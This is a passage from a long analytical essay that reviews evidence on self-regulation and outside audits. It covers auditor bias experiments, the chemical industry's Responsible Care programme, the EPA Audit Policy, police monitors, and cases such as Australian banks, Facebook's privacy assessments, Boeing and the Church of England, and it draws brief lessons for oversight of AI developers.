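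*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports an experiment with 139 professional auditors from one of the four largest American accounting firms. Each auditor read five invented cases to which accounting rules gave no clear answer. In one, a company pays $200m for a failing football team whose debts exceed its assets by $12m, and records the $212m difference as an asset called goodwill. Half of the auditors read that the company had hired them, and half that they were working for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time, and the second group 21%.

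The gap is modest, but nobody had anything to gain from it. The auditors also had reasons to be on their guard. They had signed a consent form headed "Auditor independence and bias", and all had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after being convicted of obstructing justice.

Two further experiments, each with 112 paid volunteers, tested whether people believed their own slanted judgements. Volunteers played the buyer or seller of a fictional company, or an agent advising one of them. After advising their side, the agents wrote a valuation that only the experimenter would see, and earned an extra $3 if it came within $3m of a figure set by eight professors. Agents who had been exaggerating on purpose would have stopped at this point, because exaggerating could lose them the bonus.

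In the first of these experiments, sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6m on average and buyers' agents at $9.8m, against the professors' $14m. Buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuation by about $0.1m, but their average was $4.2m below the professors'. In the second, where all agents earned a flat fee, the gap between sellers' and buyers' agents was smaller but still more than $5m. Over half of the agents bet that they were within $1.5m of the professors, and only a quarter were right.

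Working for one side seems to have been enough to bias the agents, and the incentives that the researchers varied made surprisingly little difference. Agents on a flat fee were not significantly less biased in private than those who got a share of the deal or hoped for more work from the same client. Agents who never met their clients were slightly less biased than those who had chatted with them, but that difference was not significant either.

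These results call for caution because the $3 reward was small, nobody faced punishment for a bad valuation, and some agents may have repeated their public view just to be consistent. Advising a buyer is also more openly partisan than auditing a company. But the results do suggest a limit to what assigned checkers and flat fees can achieve, since the experimenters assigned the roles and paid the fees, and the flat-fee agents still favoured their side. The new scheme in Gujarat may have worked partly because auditors stopped thinking of the plant as their client.

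### When nobody can repeat the reading

The finding that checkers lean towards whoever hired them probably applies to reviews of AI developers too. Moore and colleagues found it in questions without a clear answer, and many questions about AI are like that. The finding that a reform can largely correct the problem within two years is harder to apply, because the reform relied so much on measurement. Catching false readings and paying bonuses for true ones was possible only because a second team could sample the same outlet a week or two later and expect roughly the same figure.

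Some claims by AI developers allow this kind of check. If a company says its filter blocks 99% of requests for help with a biological weapon, another team can rerun the test. But two honest experts can read the same evidence and disagree about whether a model is misaligned. An accuracy bonus would then reward the first expert for predicting the second's conclusion.

Random assignment and a common fund need no measuring instrument, and they can reveal bias even where nobody knows the right answer. The football-team case had no agreed solution, but the difference between the two groups of auditors showed that who the client was affected their answers. Detecting that 8-point gap took about 130 auditors, each judging five cases. There are too few frontier AI developers for a comparison on that scale, so a bias of that size could persist for years without anyone being able to demonstrate it.

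Assigning auditors is also harder when the subject is more complicated. A pollution auditor can sample a new factory in a day, but an outsider may need months to understand how an AI company tests its models. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning a client's books is expensive. That would save effort but give the auditor more time to start seeing things from the company's side.

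## Statistics from industries that police themselves

Some industries have policed themselves for decades, long enough for public records to show how their members behaved. Unlike the factories in the Gujarat experiment, those members chose to take part, so researchers have to separate the effect of a programme from existing differences between firms that join and firms that don't.

### The chemical industry's promise

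In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry as a whole fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the industry's main American trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care, which every member had to join.

Responsible Care was in effect a yearly self-review. Its codes listed more than 100 management practices. Each company assessed its own progress in adopting them and sent the result to the association, signed by the chief executive. The codes set no limits on emissions. One called for "ongoing reduction" of waste, which a company could meet by using less office paper. No outsider had to check the assessments, and the association expelled no company for falling short.

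King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members cut their pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register to which American factories have reported their toxic emissions since 1987. They studied 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but these were large and owned about a third of the facilities. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity and calculated whether each facility emitted more or less than expected for its size and line of business.

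When Responsible Care began, its members polluted more than expected. Firms with poor records may have joined for the programme's advice or for the protection of its reputation. Comparing pollution levels would have wrongly attributed members' earlier emissions to the programme, so King and Lenox compared rates of improvement. They also adjusted for each firm's starting point, size and how well known it was, which they measured by asking business students whether they recognised its name.

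Members improved about 0.045 standard deviations a year more slowly than non-members. From 1990, non-members' yearly rate of reduction was about 11 percentage points higher than in the late 1980s, while members' was only about 2 points higher.

This doesn't prove that the programme did harm. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms, or may already have made the cheap cuts. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself, which removes lasting differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant. But that test relies on the few firms that joined or left after 1990, so it could easily miss a real effect. The safest conclusion is that King and Lenox found no sign of members improving faster than other firms.

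Comparing members with non-members would miss any benefit that Responsible Care brought to both groups. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. If the programme raised what the public expected of every chemical plant, it would have led non-members to improve too. King and Lenox suggest that it may have turned critics' attention towards the firms outside it. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and greater efficiency.

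### Correcting for who joins

In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger addressed selection more directly. They looked for instrumental variables, here circumstances that make a firm more likely to join but don't otherwise affect pollution at the plant under study. In their example, local regulators press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. That may persuade Dow to join Responsible Care, which would also cover its Louisiana plant, where nothing else has changed. If plants like the one in Louisiana then become cleaner than similar plants whose owners felt no such pressure, the programme is a likely cause.

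The method fails if Dow's engineers take what they learned in New Jersey to Louisiana, because the Louisiana plant would improve for a reason unrelated to the programme. In this example, though, the error would make Responsible Care look better than it was, so it wouldn't explain an unfavourable result.

In the version published in 2013, which covered 3,278 plants and 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001, members' plants emitted 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants owned by non-members. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so membership set plants back roughly four years.

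The size of that effect is doubtful, because the estimate changed a great deal between versions. In an earlier draft, which covered 2,735 plants, members' air pollution per employee was only 3% to 5% higher than that of equivalent plants, and chance could explain the difference. In the published version, it was 15.1% higher. In both versions, the programme didn't noticeably reduce pollution. Even in the draft, the 95% confidence interval ran from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase, so any benefit was probably small.

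In the draft, membership appeared to raise pollution per employee by about 20% before the correction for selection. Most of that apparent effect came from the kind of firm that joined.

*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) reached a different result for accidents. It applied a similar method to 2,963 plants over the same years and found that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of more than two-thirds. The study used pollution rules that pushed firms to join as its instruments, assuming that those rules had no direct effect on accidents. That assumption may not hold, because a plant that installs new equipment to cut its emissions may also become safer.

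If both results are right, the most likely explanation is that an explosion wrecks the company's own equipment and injures its own staff, whereas pollution mostly harms the neighbours. King and Lenox had pointed out that an industry programme can spread know-how when the improvement also benefits the firm that makes it. Responsible Care may have taught companies how to prevent accidents, which they already wanted to do, without giving them a reason to pay to reduce pollution.

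### What outside certification added

The trade association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, overhauled the programme in 2002. It required outside auditors to certify each member's management system, the procedures a company uses to set environmental and safety goals and track its progress. Certification began in 2005, and all members had to complete it by the end of 2007.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with other chemical plants before and after third-party certification began, using a sample of 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. On average, certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions.

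A 2013 draft by Vidovic and colleagues gives more detail, using 409 plants owned by members and 526 others. The result of its simplest comparison depends heavily on which kind of average is used. In the table below, the "typical plant" is the geometric mean, which is calculated from logarithms so that a few giant plants can't dominate it.

| Yearly air emissions per plant, in pounds | Before 2005 | From 2005 | Change |
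|---|---|---|---|
| Members, ordinary average | 190,000 | 120,000 | −37% |
| Non-members, ordinary average | 98,000 | 80,000 | −18% |
| Members, typical plant | 10,800 | 5,800 | −46% |
| Non-members, typical plant | 770 | 390 | −50% |

On average, members improved about twice as fast after certification was introduced. But a few very large plants account for most of the pounds, and the typical member's plant did slightly worse than the typical non-member's. An association advertising certification could truthfully publish only the first two rows.

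Vidovic and colleagues estimated that certification left members' emissions about 5% higher, after adjusting for differences between plants and for general trends. The margin of error runs from roughly 12% lower to 26% higher, so a modest reduction is still possible. Members did better in 2009 and 2010 than in 2005, perhaps because certification takes time to work, or perhaps because members' factories cut production more than others did during the recession.

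To deal with selection, they kept only plants that stayed in or out of the programme throughout, so that a dirty plant changing hands couldn't distort the comparison. They also estimated how likely each plant's owner was to be a member and adjusted for that, which barely changed the results. Timing is a bigger worry, because companies knew from 2002 that auditors were coming, and any that cleaned up early would have made the change in 2005 look smaller.

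What the auditors checked may explain the result better than any statistical problem. Companies had to show a working management system and progress towards their goals, but the standard set no limit on emissions. A plant could pass by keeping its procedures in order while polluting about as much as before. Bromley and Powell thought this kind of decoupling was becoming more common.

Certification doesn't seem to have reduced accidents either. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 facilities between 1996 and 2010 and found no significant average effect. Accidents are rare, though, so a moderate improvement would be hard to detect even in a sample of that size.

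The American Chemistry Council reports in *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) that nearly 1,200 member facilities undergo third-party audits and that its members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. Without figures for similar plants outside the programme, we can't tell whether members did better than they would have without it.

### Companies that confess

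The US Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy, adopted in 1995, rewards companies for reporting particular violations, whereas Responsible Care asked them to promise general improvement. A company that finds a violation through its own audit, reports it promptly and corrects it can escape the punitive part of the fine, though the agency can still recover whatever the company saved by breaking the law. This is close to the discount that Kaplow and Shavell recommended, but it also rewards the company for auditing itself.

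Companies may disclose only minor violations. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Pfaff and Sanchirico compared violations disclosed under the policy with those the agency found itself, and concluded that the typical disclosed violation was relatively minor. The number of disclosures is therefore a poor measure of how much harm the policy prevents.

Toffel and Short (2011) found in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* that companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later improved both their legal compliance and their environmental performance. This is some of the best evidence that self-review can be followed by better outcomes.

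Selection could produce the same pattern. A conscientious new plant manager might order an audit, report what it finds and replace the leaking valves for reasons unrelated to the Audit Policy. Toffel and Short compared disclosing facilities with similar ones that had not disclosed, before and after the disclosure. This controls for differences that appear in the records, but not for a change of manager, which the records don't include.

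Toffel and Short also found that regulators shifted enforcement away from companies that confessed. Inspectors who visit less often will find fewer violations even if nothing has improved. The 2008 version of the study also counted abnormal events that released toxic pollution, a measure that doesn't depend on inspections, and those declined too. But companies generally report such releases themselves, so even this measure depends partly on their honesty.

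In that version, Toffel and Short found strong evidence of improvement only among facilities with clean past records. A regulator that relaxed its scrutiny of every facility that reported its own violations would therefore be making a mistake with those that had a history of violations, which need the most scrutiny.

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, looked at what makes companies keep a promise to police themselves. They studied facilities subject to the federal Clean Air Act and considered three influences separately:

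- *Surveillance.* Facilities were more likely to keep the promise when regulators watched them and their competitors closely.
- *Explicit threats.* Facilities were more likely to keep it if they had made it without a regulator threatening to punish them.
- *Past compliance.* Facilities with a poor record were significantly less likely to keep it.

Ayres and Braithwaite would have expected the effect of surveillance, but the result for threats is more surprising. Short and Toffel's explanation is that self-regulation draws on a company's own sense of obligation, which coercion can weaken. A manager who starts an audit programme to satisfy an inspector may lose interest once the inspector stops calling.

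But regulators presumably threaten companies they already distrust, often with good reason. Short and Toffel examined past compliance separately, which partly addresses this problem, but an inspector may know things about a plant that never reached its official record. So it would be rash to conclude that threats backfire. For AI, the finding at least gives a reason to distinguish a review begun under a specific threat from one begun under steady scrutiny, though both are responses to external pressure.

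### Police departments with and without a monitor

American police departments provide a rare comparison between reform with an outside monitor and reform without one. A 1994 law lets the federal Department of Justice investigate a department it suspects of a pattern of misconduct. By 2017 it had investigated 69 law enforcement agencies and reached settlements with 40. Half of these were consent decrees, which a court can enforce, and the rest were agreements with no enforcement mechanism. A judge may also appoint a monitor to check whether the department carries out the reforms.

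Goh studied killings by police from 2000 to 2016 across more than 900 departments, 36 of which had experienced some federal intervention. The counts came from Fatal Encounters, a database compiled from public records, news reports and volunteers' contributions. According to Goh's 2020 summary for the London School of Economics, departments that the Justice Department investigated were later responsible for 27% fewer deaths. Consent decrees without a court-appointed monitor made no significant difference. Those with a monitor were associated with a 29% reduction, as Goh reports in *Consent decrees can reduce the number of police-related killings*.

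The Justice Department investigates when it suspects something is wrong, often after a notorious death, so regression to the mean could explain some of the fall in killings. Goh's data follow police departments under investigation from year to year, alongside hundreds where the government did not intervene. The comparison helps separate the effect of an intervention from national trends and lasting differences between cities. It is less useful for ruling out regression to the mean, because the investigated departments may have been the only ones going through a temporary bad spell.

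Judges also don't assign monitors at random. A city that accepts a monitor may have a mayor who wants reform, or a problem so serious that it had more room to improve. With only 36 departments divided among several kinds of intervention, a few cities could also strongly affect each estimate. Goh's journal article draws more tentative conclusions than the summary. It reports little evidence that decrees aimed at the use of force reduced killings, and some evidence that other forms of intervention did.

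The figures are also puzzling because consent decrees follow investigations, so departments with unmonitored decrees had also been through the step that seemed to reduce deaths by 27%. Perhaps the attention of federal investigators restrains officers for a while, and the effect fades after the settlement unless a monitor stays. Or there may have been too few unmonitored decrees to measure their effect properly. Critics of federal intervention also raise the possibility that officers under scrutiny make fewer stops and arrests, in which case deaths could fall without officers becoming more careful in the encounters that remain.

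### Why the results differ

Outside checks appear to have helped in Gujarat and in some police departments, but not in Responsible Care. This may be partly because auditors in Gujarat measured chimney emissions, while the chemical industry's auditors certified procedures.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the evidence on another procedural standard, ISO 14001, is mixed. ISO 14001 is an international certificate for environmental management systems, and the American Chemistry Council modelled its own certification on it. Vidovic and colleagues describe two careful studies, by Potoski and Prakash (2005) and Toffel (2006), in which certified facilities cut their emissions more than uncertified ones. But King and colleagues (2005) found no link between certification and lower emissions.

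Selection may explain some of this disagreement. Companies usually choose to seek ISO 14001 certification, so those already improving may be more likely to apply. The American Chemistry Council required certification of all its members, including those that had done little. If a certificate mainly identifies companies that were going to improve anyway, voluntary certification should show better results than compulsory certification, which is roughly what these studies found.

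The consequences of a bad report also matter. A police monitor works for a judge who can enforce the decree, and Gujarat's regulator could cut off a factory's electricity. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear companies inspect one another's plants. The institute twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the federal nuclear regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. Rees, who studied the institute in detail, judged it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. The institute also had advantages few industries share, including a small membership and limited competition on price.

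King later argued in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that effective programmes need both pressure from governments or campaigners and impartial checks on whether members comply. Responsible Care added third-party checks in 2005, but its members faced no obvious new penalty for polluting. The disappointing results that followed are consistent with his view, but don't prove it.

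The contrast between the Audit Policy and Responsible Care probably has more to do with what companies promised. Under the Audit Policy, a company reports a specific violation to a regulator and must correct it, so failure is easy to recognise. Responsible Care members promised continuous improvement without saying how much. The companies also differed. The clearest gains under the Audit Policy came from facilities with good records, while Responsible Care attracted firms that polluted more than their peers.

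Most of the chemical studies were possible only because federal law had required factories to report their emissions every year in a standard form, whether or not they joined a self-regulation program. King and Lenox remarked that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. AI is still one of them because it has no comparable long-running record of the harm each developer causes. Researchers therefore can't yet test in the same way whether companies that publish safety frameworks cause less harm.

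## Case studies of organisations told to examine themselves

Where there is no public register of harm, researchers often have to follow single organisations over time to see whether they kept their promises. These case studies give a skewed picture because people choose famous cases. Few people read a privacy assessment of a company that then stays out of trouble. Facebook's assessments became well known because a scandal showed what they had missed, and anyone who studied only such cases would conclude that self-reviews always fail.

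The first of the five cases below partly avoids this problem, because an Australian regulator gave 36 institutions the same instruction at the same time, before anyone knew which of them would carry it out well. But the public can follow what happened next only at the largest banks.

### Thirty-six boards in Australia

In May 2018 an inquiry into the Commonwealth Bank of Australia (CBA) found that financial success had made the bank complacent about risks other than losing money, such as breaking the law or mistreating customers. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks, insurers and pension funds and had set up the inquiry, then asked the boards of 36 other institutions to assess whether they had the same weaknesses. APRA deliberately let each board choose its own method, and treated the choice as a sign of how seriously the board took the task.

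All 36 had replied by mid-December. APRA's *Self-assessments of governance, accountability and culture* (2019) found that most institutions had examined themselves critically, and many had hired consultants to challenge their conclusions. A few had treated the exercise as a formality, arguing that the CBA's problems could not arise in a business of their size or type. Only a few assessments contained new insights. Directors and senior managers already knew about most of the weaknesses, and had let some persist for years because other projects came first. Still, many institutions found it uncomfortable to see all the faults in one place.

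The assessments were least critical of the people who had to endorse them. Many described a respected board and a strong executive team while reporting weaknesses in most of the areas those people oversaw. APRA asked whether leaders had a blind spot about their own effectiveness. Experiments by Moore and colleagues on biased judgement suggest that such praise can be sincere.

As Argyris would have predicted, the planned remedies dealt mainly with old computer systems, poor data and missing documentation. Only a minority of institutions mentioned problems such as staff being afraid to speak up. One institution had split the work of fixing a known fault into separate tasks and given them to different managers. When it looked again several years later, the fault was still there and all the original managers had left.

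In July 2019 APRA (2019) ordered three of the largest banks, ANZ, National Australia Bank (NAB) and Westpac, to each hold an extra A$500m of capital until they had closed the gaps they had identified. The banks kept the money, unlike with a fine, but capital is an expensive way to fund a bank. Because the order penalised the banks for faults they had reported themselves, it carried the risk that Arlen had described: a board that expected the penalty might have reported less. APRA partly guarded against that by planning to question boards that had not been self-critical enough.

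### What became of the banks

The three banks received the same request in the same year and, at first, the same add-on. The CBA, which outsiders had examined, is a rough comparison.

| Bank | Who examined it in 2018 | Largest add-on | When APRA removed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBA | An outside inquiry | A$1bn | September 2022 |
| NAB | Its own board | A$500m | March 2024 |
| Westpac | An internal team with consultants | A$1bn | October 2025 |
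| ANZ | The bank itself | A$1bn | Still in place when APRA approved a new repair plan in November 2025 |

The first of Westpac's two self-reviews, in November 2018, made 45 recommendations. A year later Australia's financial-crime agency, AUSTRAC, sued the bank over its controls on money laundering. Westpac admitted more than 23 million breaches of the law, according to AUSTRAC, and the Federal Court ordered it to pay A$1.3bn. Most of the breaches dated from before the first review, so they aren't evidence that the review failed to change the bank.

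The second review is better evidence on that point. After the lawsuit, APRA doubled the add-on and told Westpac to check whether its repair plan was still adequate. Westpac (2020) reported that it had implemented 30 of the 45 recommendations "from a design standpoint" and was still embedding them in daily work. The underlying causes were consistent with those it had found in 2018, and the repair programme had lacked momentum. So the first diagnosis had been broadly right, but the bank had been slow to act on it. APRA finished its own review later that year, and Westpac (2020) acknowledged that APRA's findings were broadly consistent with the bank's.

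Westpac then signed an undertaking that APRA could enforce in court, and appointed a consultancy, Promontory, as an independent reviewer to follow its progress. APRA (2025) removed the last of the add-on almost five years later. Promontory had by then concluded that Westpac was "a simpler, stronger bank" (quoted in Westpac's *Removal of operational risk capital overlay*, 2025). APRA's decision is stronger evidence than Promontory's conclusion because Westpac did not choose its regulator.

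ANZ's history is less encouraging. Its 2018 review produced ten main findings. In 2021 an expert hired by the bank reported significant progress, and in 2022 ANZ formally told APRA that it had completed most of the planned actions. In 2024 problems with staff conduct and risk management emerged in its markets business. APRA's *Court Enforceable Undertaking* (2025) criticises ANZ for short-term fixes and a poor understanding of root causes, and notes that the bank had itself identified many similar weaknesses in 2018.

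ANZ commissioned the consultancy Oliver Wyman to investigate the markets business, and APRA approved both the appointment and the scope. Oliver Wyman judged the bad behaviour to be isolated and the culture positive overall. It also found five root causes that could lead to serious trouble, and thought some probably existed elsewhere in the bank. APRA gave more weight to these root causes and raised the add-on to A$1bn. ANZ (2025) reported that APRA had approved its latest repair plan that November, seven years after the first review.

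NAB is the best example here of a self-review that led to lasting change. According to *Message from NAB Chairman, Philip Chronican*, the board led the review and NAB was the first bank to publish its assessment voluntarily. APRA (2024) was satisfied that the bank had finished its repairs and adequately addressed the issues it had raised. That took four years and eight months from the date of the add-on, compared with four years and four months for the CBA (APRA, 2022), so self-review did not make NAB much slower.

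The review may not have caused most of the change, though. NAB's chairman and chief executive both announced their departures in February 2019, after an industry-wide public inquiry had criticised them, and new leaders might have reformed the bank anyway. The add-on also gave NAB a continuing reason to finish, although the same add-on had much less effect at ANZ. And APRA was judging how well the bank managed risk, not how often it harmed customers.

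### Consultants proposed by the banks

In September 2010 allegations emerged that staff at several American mortgage companies were signing foreclosure documents without checking them. Federal regulators first told the companies to assess their own procedures, then sent examiners into 14 of the largest. In April 2011 they ordered all 14 to hire consultants to search the files from 2009 and 2010 for borrowers harmed by mistakes, a process called the Independent Foreclosure Review. Each company proposed a consultant, and the regulators vetted the choice for conflicts of interest. A year later they dismissed one consultant over doubts about its independence.

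The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the effort in *Foreclosure Review* (2013). About 4.3 million borrowers were eligible. Some files ran to more than 2,000 pages, and a full review of one could take 50 hours. One consultant had about 2,600 test questions and another had 16,000. The consultants could not read every file, so they took samples from groups of similar loans and planned to search further wherever they found enough errors.

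The number of errors that would prompt further investigation varied by consultant. The regulators had specified a margin of error of 3 percentage points and a confidence level of 95%, but not the error rate that consultants should expect when choosing a sample size. Eight of the 14 plans assumed a rate of zero. Under that assumption, even one error required a response, although the assumption itself seems complacent for a review of companies already in trouble. GAO described one consultant who would investigate further after a single error and another who would wait for five.

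Two borrowers with the same complaint could have had very different chances of being found, depending on which company held their mortgage. Some consultants sampled about 100 loans per group and others about 370. Suppose those with the small sample searched further after finding one error, and those with the large sample only after finding five. If 3% of the files in a group contained errors, both would have at least a 95% chance of searching further. But if the error rate were 1%, which means 100 affected borrowers in a group of 10,000 loans, consultants with the small sample would have a 63% chance of searching further (1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>). Those with the large sample would have only a 31% chance, despite reading nearly four times as many files.

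Staff at one of the regulators told GAO that they had missed some of these differences when they approved the plans. The regulators also had no objective way to tell when a consultant had found enough of the harmed borrowers to stop. A random sample from all of each company's loans would have provided an estimate of the total number of harmed borrowers to check against. Most of the consultants drew such samples, but their designs differed too much for the regulators to rely on them.

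In January 2013 the regulators began replacing the unfinished reviews with payments. By then two more companies had come under similar orders, and in the end only one of the 16 continued reviewing files. The others agreed to pay $3.9bn to about 4.4 million borrowers, an average of just under $900 each, without determining which borrowers had been harmed. GAO's *Foreclosure Review* (2014) found that the total was within a reasonable range. Most of the money reached borrowers within the year.

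The companies also promised $6bn of help to prevent foreclosures, such as easier loan terms. Most of the companies GAO interviewed expected to meet this obligation with what they were already doing, which would not be a change of conduct. The regulators were checking that the companies had suitable policies, but not testing whether staff followed them. The file reviews generally confirmed weaknesses that the regulators' own examiners had identified in 2010.

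### The assessor that approved Facebook's controls

In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American privacy enforcer, settled charges that Facebook had misled users about who could see their information. The settlement required an outside professional to assess the company's privacy programme every two years. Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC. In a letter to the FTC enclosing the first assessment, Facebook (2013) reported that the programme had been operating effectively.

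PwC reached a similar conclusion about the two years to February 2017, according to Reuters' *PwC had cleared Facebook's privacy practices in leak period* (2018). Between 2014 and 2016, the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had collected data on as many as 87 million Facebook users, according to *FOIA Cases* by the privacy campaign group EPIC. Most had never used the app that took their information, but had a friend who did. Facebook learned of the problem in December 2015, more than a year before the assessment period ended. In 2018 the public learned how many people were affected, and EPIC then obtained a redacted copy of PwC's report (EPIC, 2018).

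PwC may have been honest. Facebook let users restrict what data apps could collect through their friends, but the controls were hard to find in its settings. An assessor who asks only whether such a control works as designed can truthfully answer yes, even if it doesn't protect people. Bromley and Powell's gap between means and ends can arise this way.

In its next assessment, which covered the two years to February 2019, PwC found that Facebook had not implemented its privacy safeguards effectively, according to The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy*. The assessor, client and legal order had not changed. Facebook's controls may have got worse, but it seems more likely that PwC examined them more closely once journalists and senators were reading its work. The FTC fined Facebook $5bn that summer.

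The new settlement gave the FTC the power to approve and remove the assessor, who could no longer rely mainly on assurances from Facebook's management. In 2023 the FTC accused the company, by then called Meta, of breaking the new terms too, citing gaps and weaknesses that the assessor had found. Meta rejected the accusation as a political stunt. Under the revised arrangement, problems at least came to light without another leak, though one company's history can't show which of the changes was responsible.

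### Boeing reports on itself

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In January 2021 the Department of Justice charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the Federal Aviation Administration, because employees had misled the agency about the flight-control software involved in both accidents. The department agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing paid more than $2.5bn, most of it compensation to airlines. Boeing also had to strengthen its programme for preventing and detecting fraud, and report its progress to the department.

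Prosecutors in such cases sometimes require an independent monitor. They decided against one for Boeing, reasoning that the misconduct was not widespread and that senior managers had not taken part. The department could question Boeing at regular meetings but relied heavily on what the company told it.

On 5 January 2024, two days before Boeing's three-year agreement with the Department of Justice was due to end, a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight. Investigators found that the bolts meant to secure it were missing when the plane left the factory. In February, experts convened by the FAA described a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior management and other employees over safety culture. In May, the Department of Justice told a court that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to design, implement and enforce an adequate anti-fraud programme. Boeing replied that it had honoured the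 terms.

The agreement concerned fraud, not workmanship, so the missing bolts did not prove a breach. The timing is still awkward for advocates of self-reporting. Three years of Boeing's own reports had led to no public finding that the programme was inadequate. The department announced such a finding four months after an accident that made world headlines.

In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty and accept a monitor. A federal judge rejected that deal in December, partly because of how the Justice Department proposed to choose the monitor. In 2025 the department agreed to drop the prosecution in exchange for more than $1.1bn in fines, compensation and spending on safety and compliance. The new deal replaced the monitor with an independent consultant, so Boeing would again choose and pay the person who checked on it, even though its own reports had not revealed its earlier breach. The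 judge dismissed the charge that November but made clear he thought the deal did too little to hold the company to account.

### Two searches of the Church of England's files

The Church of England's reviews come closest to a repeated measurement, because reviewers searched similar records twice. In 2007, after several court cases involving clergy, the bishops ordered every diocese (a church district under a bishop) to search its files for child abuse allegations that nobody had dealt with properly. In 2010 the Church announced that reviewers had examined more than 40,000 files and found 13 cases that needed formal action.

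Survivors of abuse did not believe the figure. The Church eventually asked a panel led by Roger Singleton, a former head of the children's charity Barnardo's, to examine the review. The panel reported in 2018 that some dioceses had done the review badly, and that the Church's public statement had understated what the other dioceses had found. A national public inquiry into child abuse was also questioning bishops under oath at the time. The Church ordered a second review, in which independent reviewers searched about 75,000 files and identified 383 new cases. It published the results in October 2022.

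The first review therefore reported about one case for every 3,000 files and the second about one for every 200. These rates exaggerate the difference in thoroughness, because the second review also covered abuse of vulnerable adults and counted new cases, while the first counted only those needing formal action. The second review found 168 cases involving children, or roughly one for every 450 files, which is still about seven times the first review's rate. Some of the remaining difference comes from how the Church summarised the first review, since dioceses had told it about more than 13 cases. The rest presumably reflects better searching by people who had less reason to want to find nothing.

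The second review led to 26 national recommendations, mostly about training, record-keeping and procedures. The Church has been slower to give up control. In 2024 Alexis Jay, who had chaired the public inquiry, recommended handing the protection of children and vulnerable adults to an independent charity. In February 2025 the Church's governing assembly chose a weaker version that moved national staff to an outside employer but left local teams under their dioceses for the time being. The Archbishop of Canterbury, Justin Welby, had resigned in November 2024 after a separate review concluded that he could have done more about a serial abuser whose crimes senior clergy had known about since 2013.

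### How far each response went

All five cases produced procedural change and some restatement, though for the Australian boards the restatement was only praise of themselves. The cases differ more in what each organisation had to do before the pressure on it eased.

| Case | What eased the pressure | Furthest response that outsiders confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| NAB | The regulator's satisfaction with the repairs | Procedural change that the regulator judged adequate |
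| Foreclosure review | A negotiated payment | Compensation, with little sign of changed conduct |
| Facebook, before 2018 | A favourable opinion, every two years, from a firm it had hired | Restatement |
| Boeing | Three years without a finding of breach | Procedural change that prosecutors judged inadequate |
| Church of England, first review | Publication of the results | Restatement, mostly |

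The organisations that could satisfy their critics with a document, or by waiting, changed little until a scandal broke or a persistent group of outsiders intervened. NAB and later Westpac had to persuade a regulator that could keep the penalty in place indefinitely, and both eventually did. This fits the worked example of a company deciding whether to look for faults. But ANZ faced the same regulator and a capital add-on that doubled, and it still had many of its 2018 weaknesses in 2025. An open-ended penalty seems to help, but it can't ensure that a bank understands its own problems.

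Ignorance was rarely the main obstacle to change. Australian bank directors knew about most of their banks' faults before anyone asked, Facebook had known about Cambridge Analytica for more than two years before the scandal, and some dioceses had reported more cases than the Church announced. In each case somebody inside knew, and the organisation did too little about it. This weakens one common argument for self-review, that insiders know where to look. They often do, but a review that tells leaders what they already know won't change much unless it also makes the consequences of inaction worse for them.

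None of the five cases has a published count of the harm itself, made the same way before and after the review. Regulators judged the banks' management, GAO assessed a process, and the Church counted old cases it had missed. Outcomes may still have changed in some cases, most plausibly at NAB.

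## What hospitals recommend after investigating their own accidents

Hospitals investigate serious accidents so routinely that researchers can count and grade what the investigators recommend. Most of these accidents never made the news, so the counts avoid the case studies' bias towards scandals. The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, has required such investigations since 1997, and most states require them too. The Australian state of Victoria also makes hospitals send their findings to a state agency. The hospital's own staff usually carry out the investigation.

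### Root cause analysis, step by step

Hospitals usually use root cause analysis, in which investigators look for the conditions that allowed an accident to happen rather than for a person to blame. Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Our current approach to root cause analysis*, studied 302 of these analyses, carried out at a large American teaching hospital between 2001 and 2008. In one case, a count of surgical sponges was wrong, so staff X-rayed the patient's abdomen. The X-ray did not cover the whole abdomen, and nobody saw the sponge that the surgeons had left inside.

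*Root causes and fields of action to address unplanned hospitalisation*, a study of long-term care, follows a standard account of the method in dividing it into four steps. In the sponge case they would look roughly like this:

1. *Collect the facts.* The investigators read the patient's records and interview the surgeon, the nurses and the radiologist.
2. *Chart the events.* They put the wrong count, the X-ray and the missed sponge in order, and note what contributed to each.
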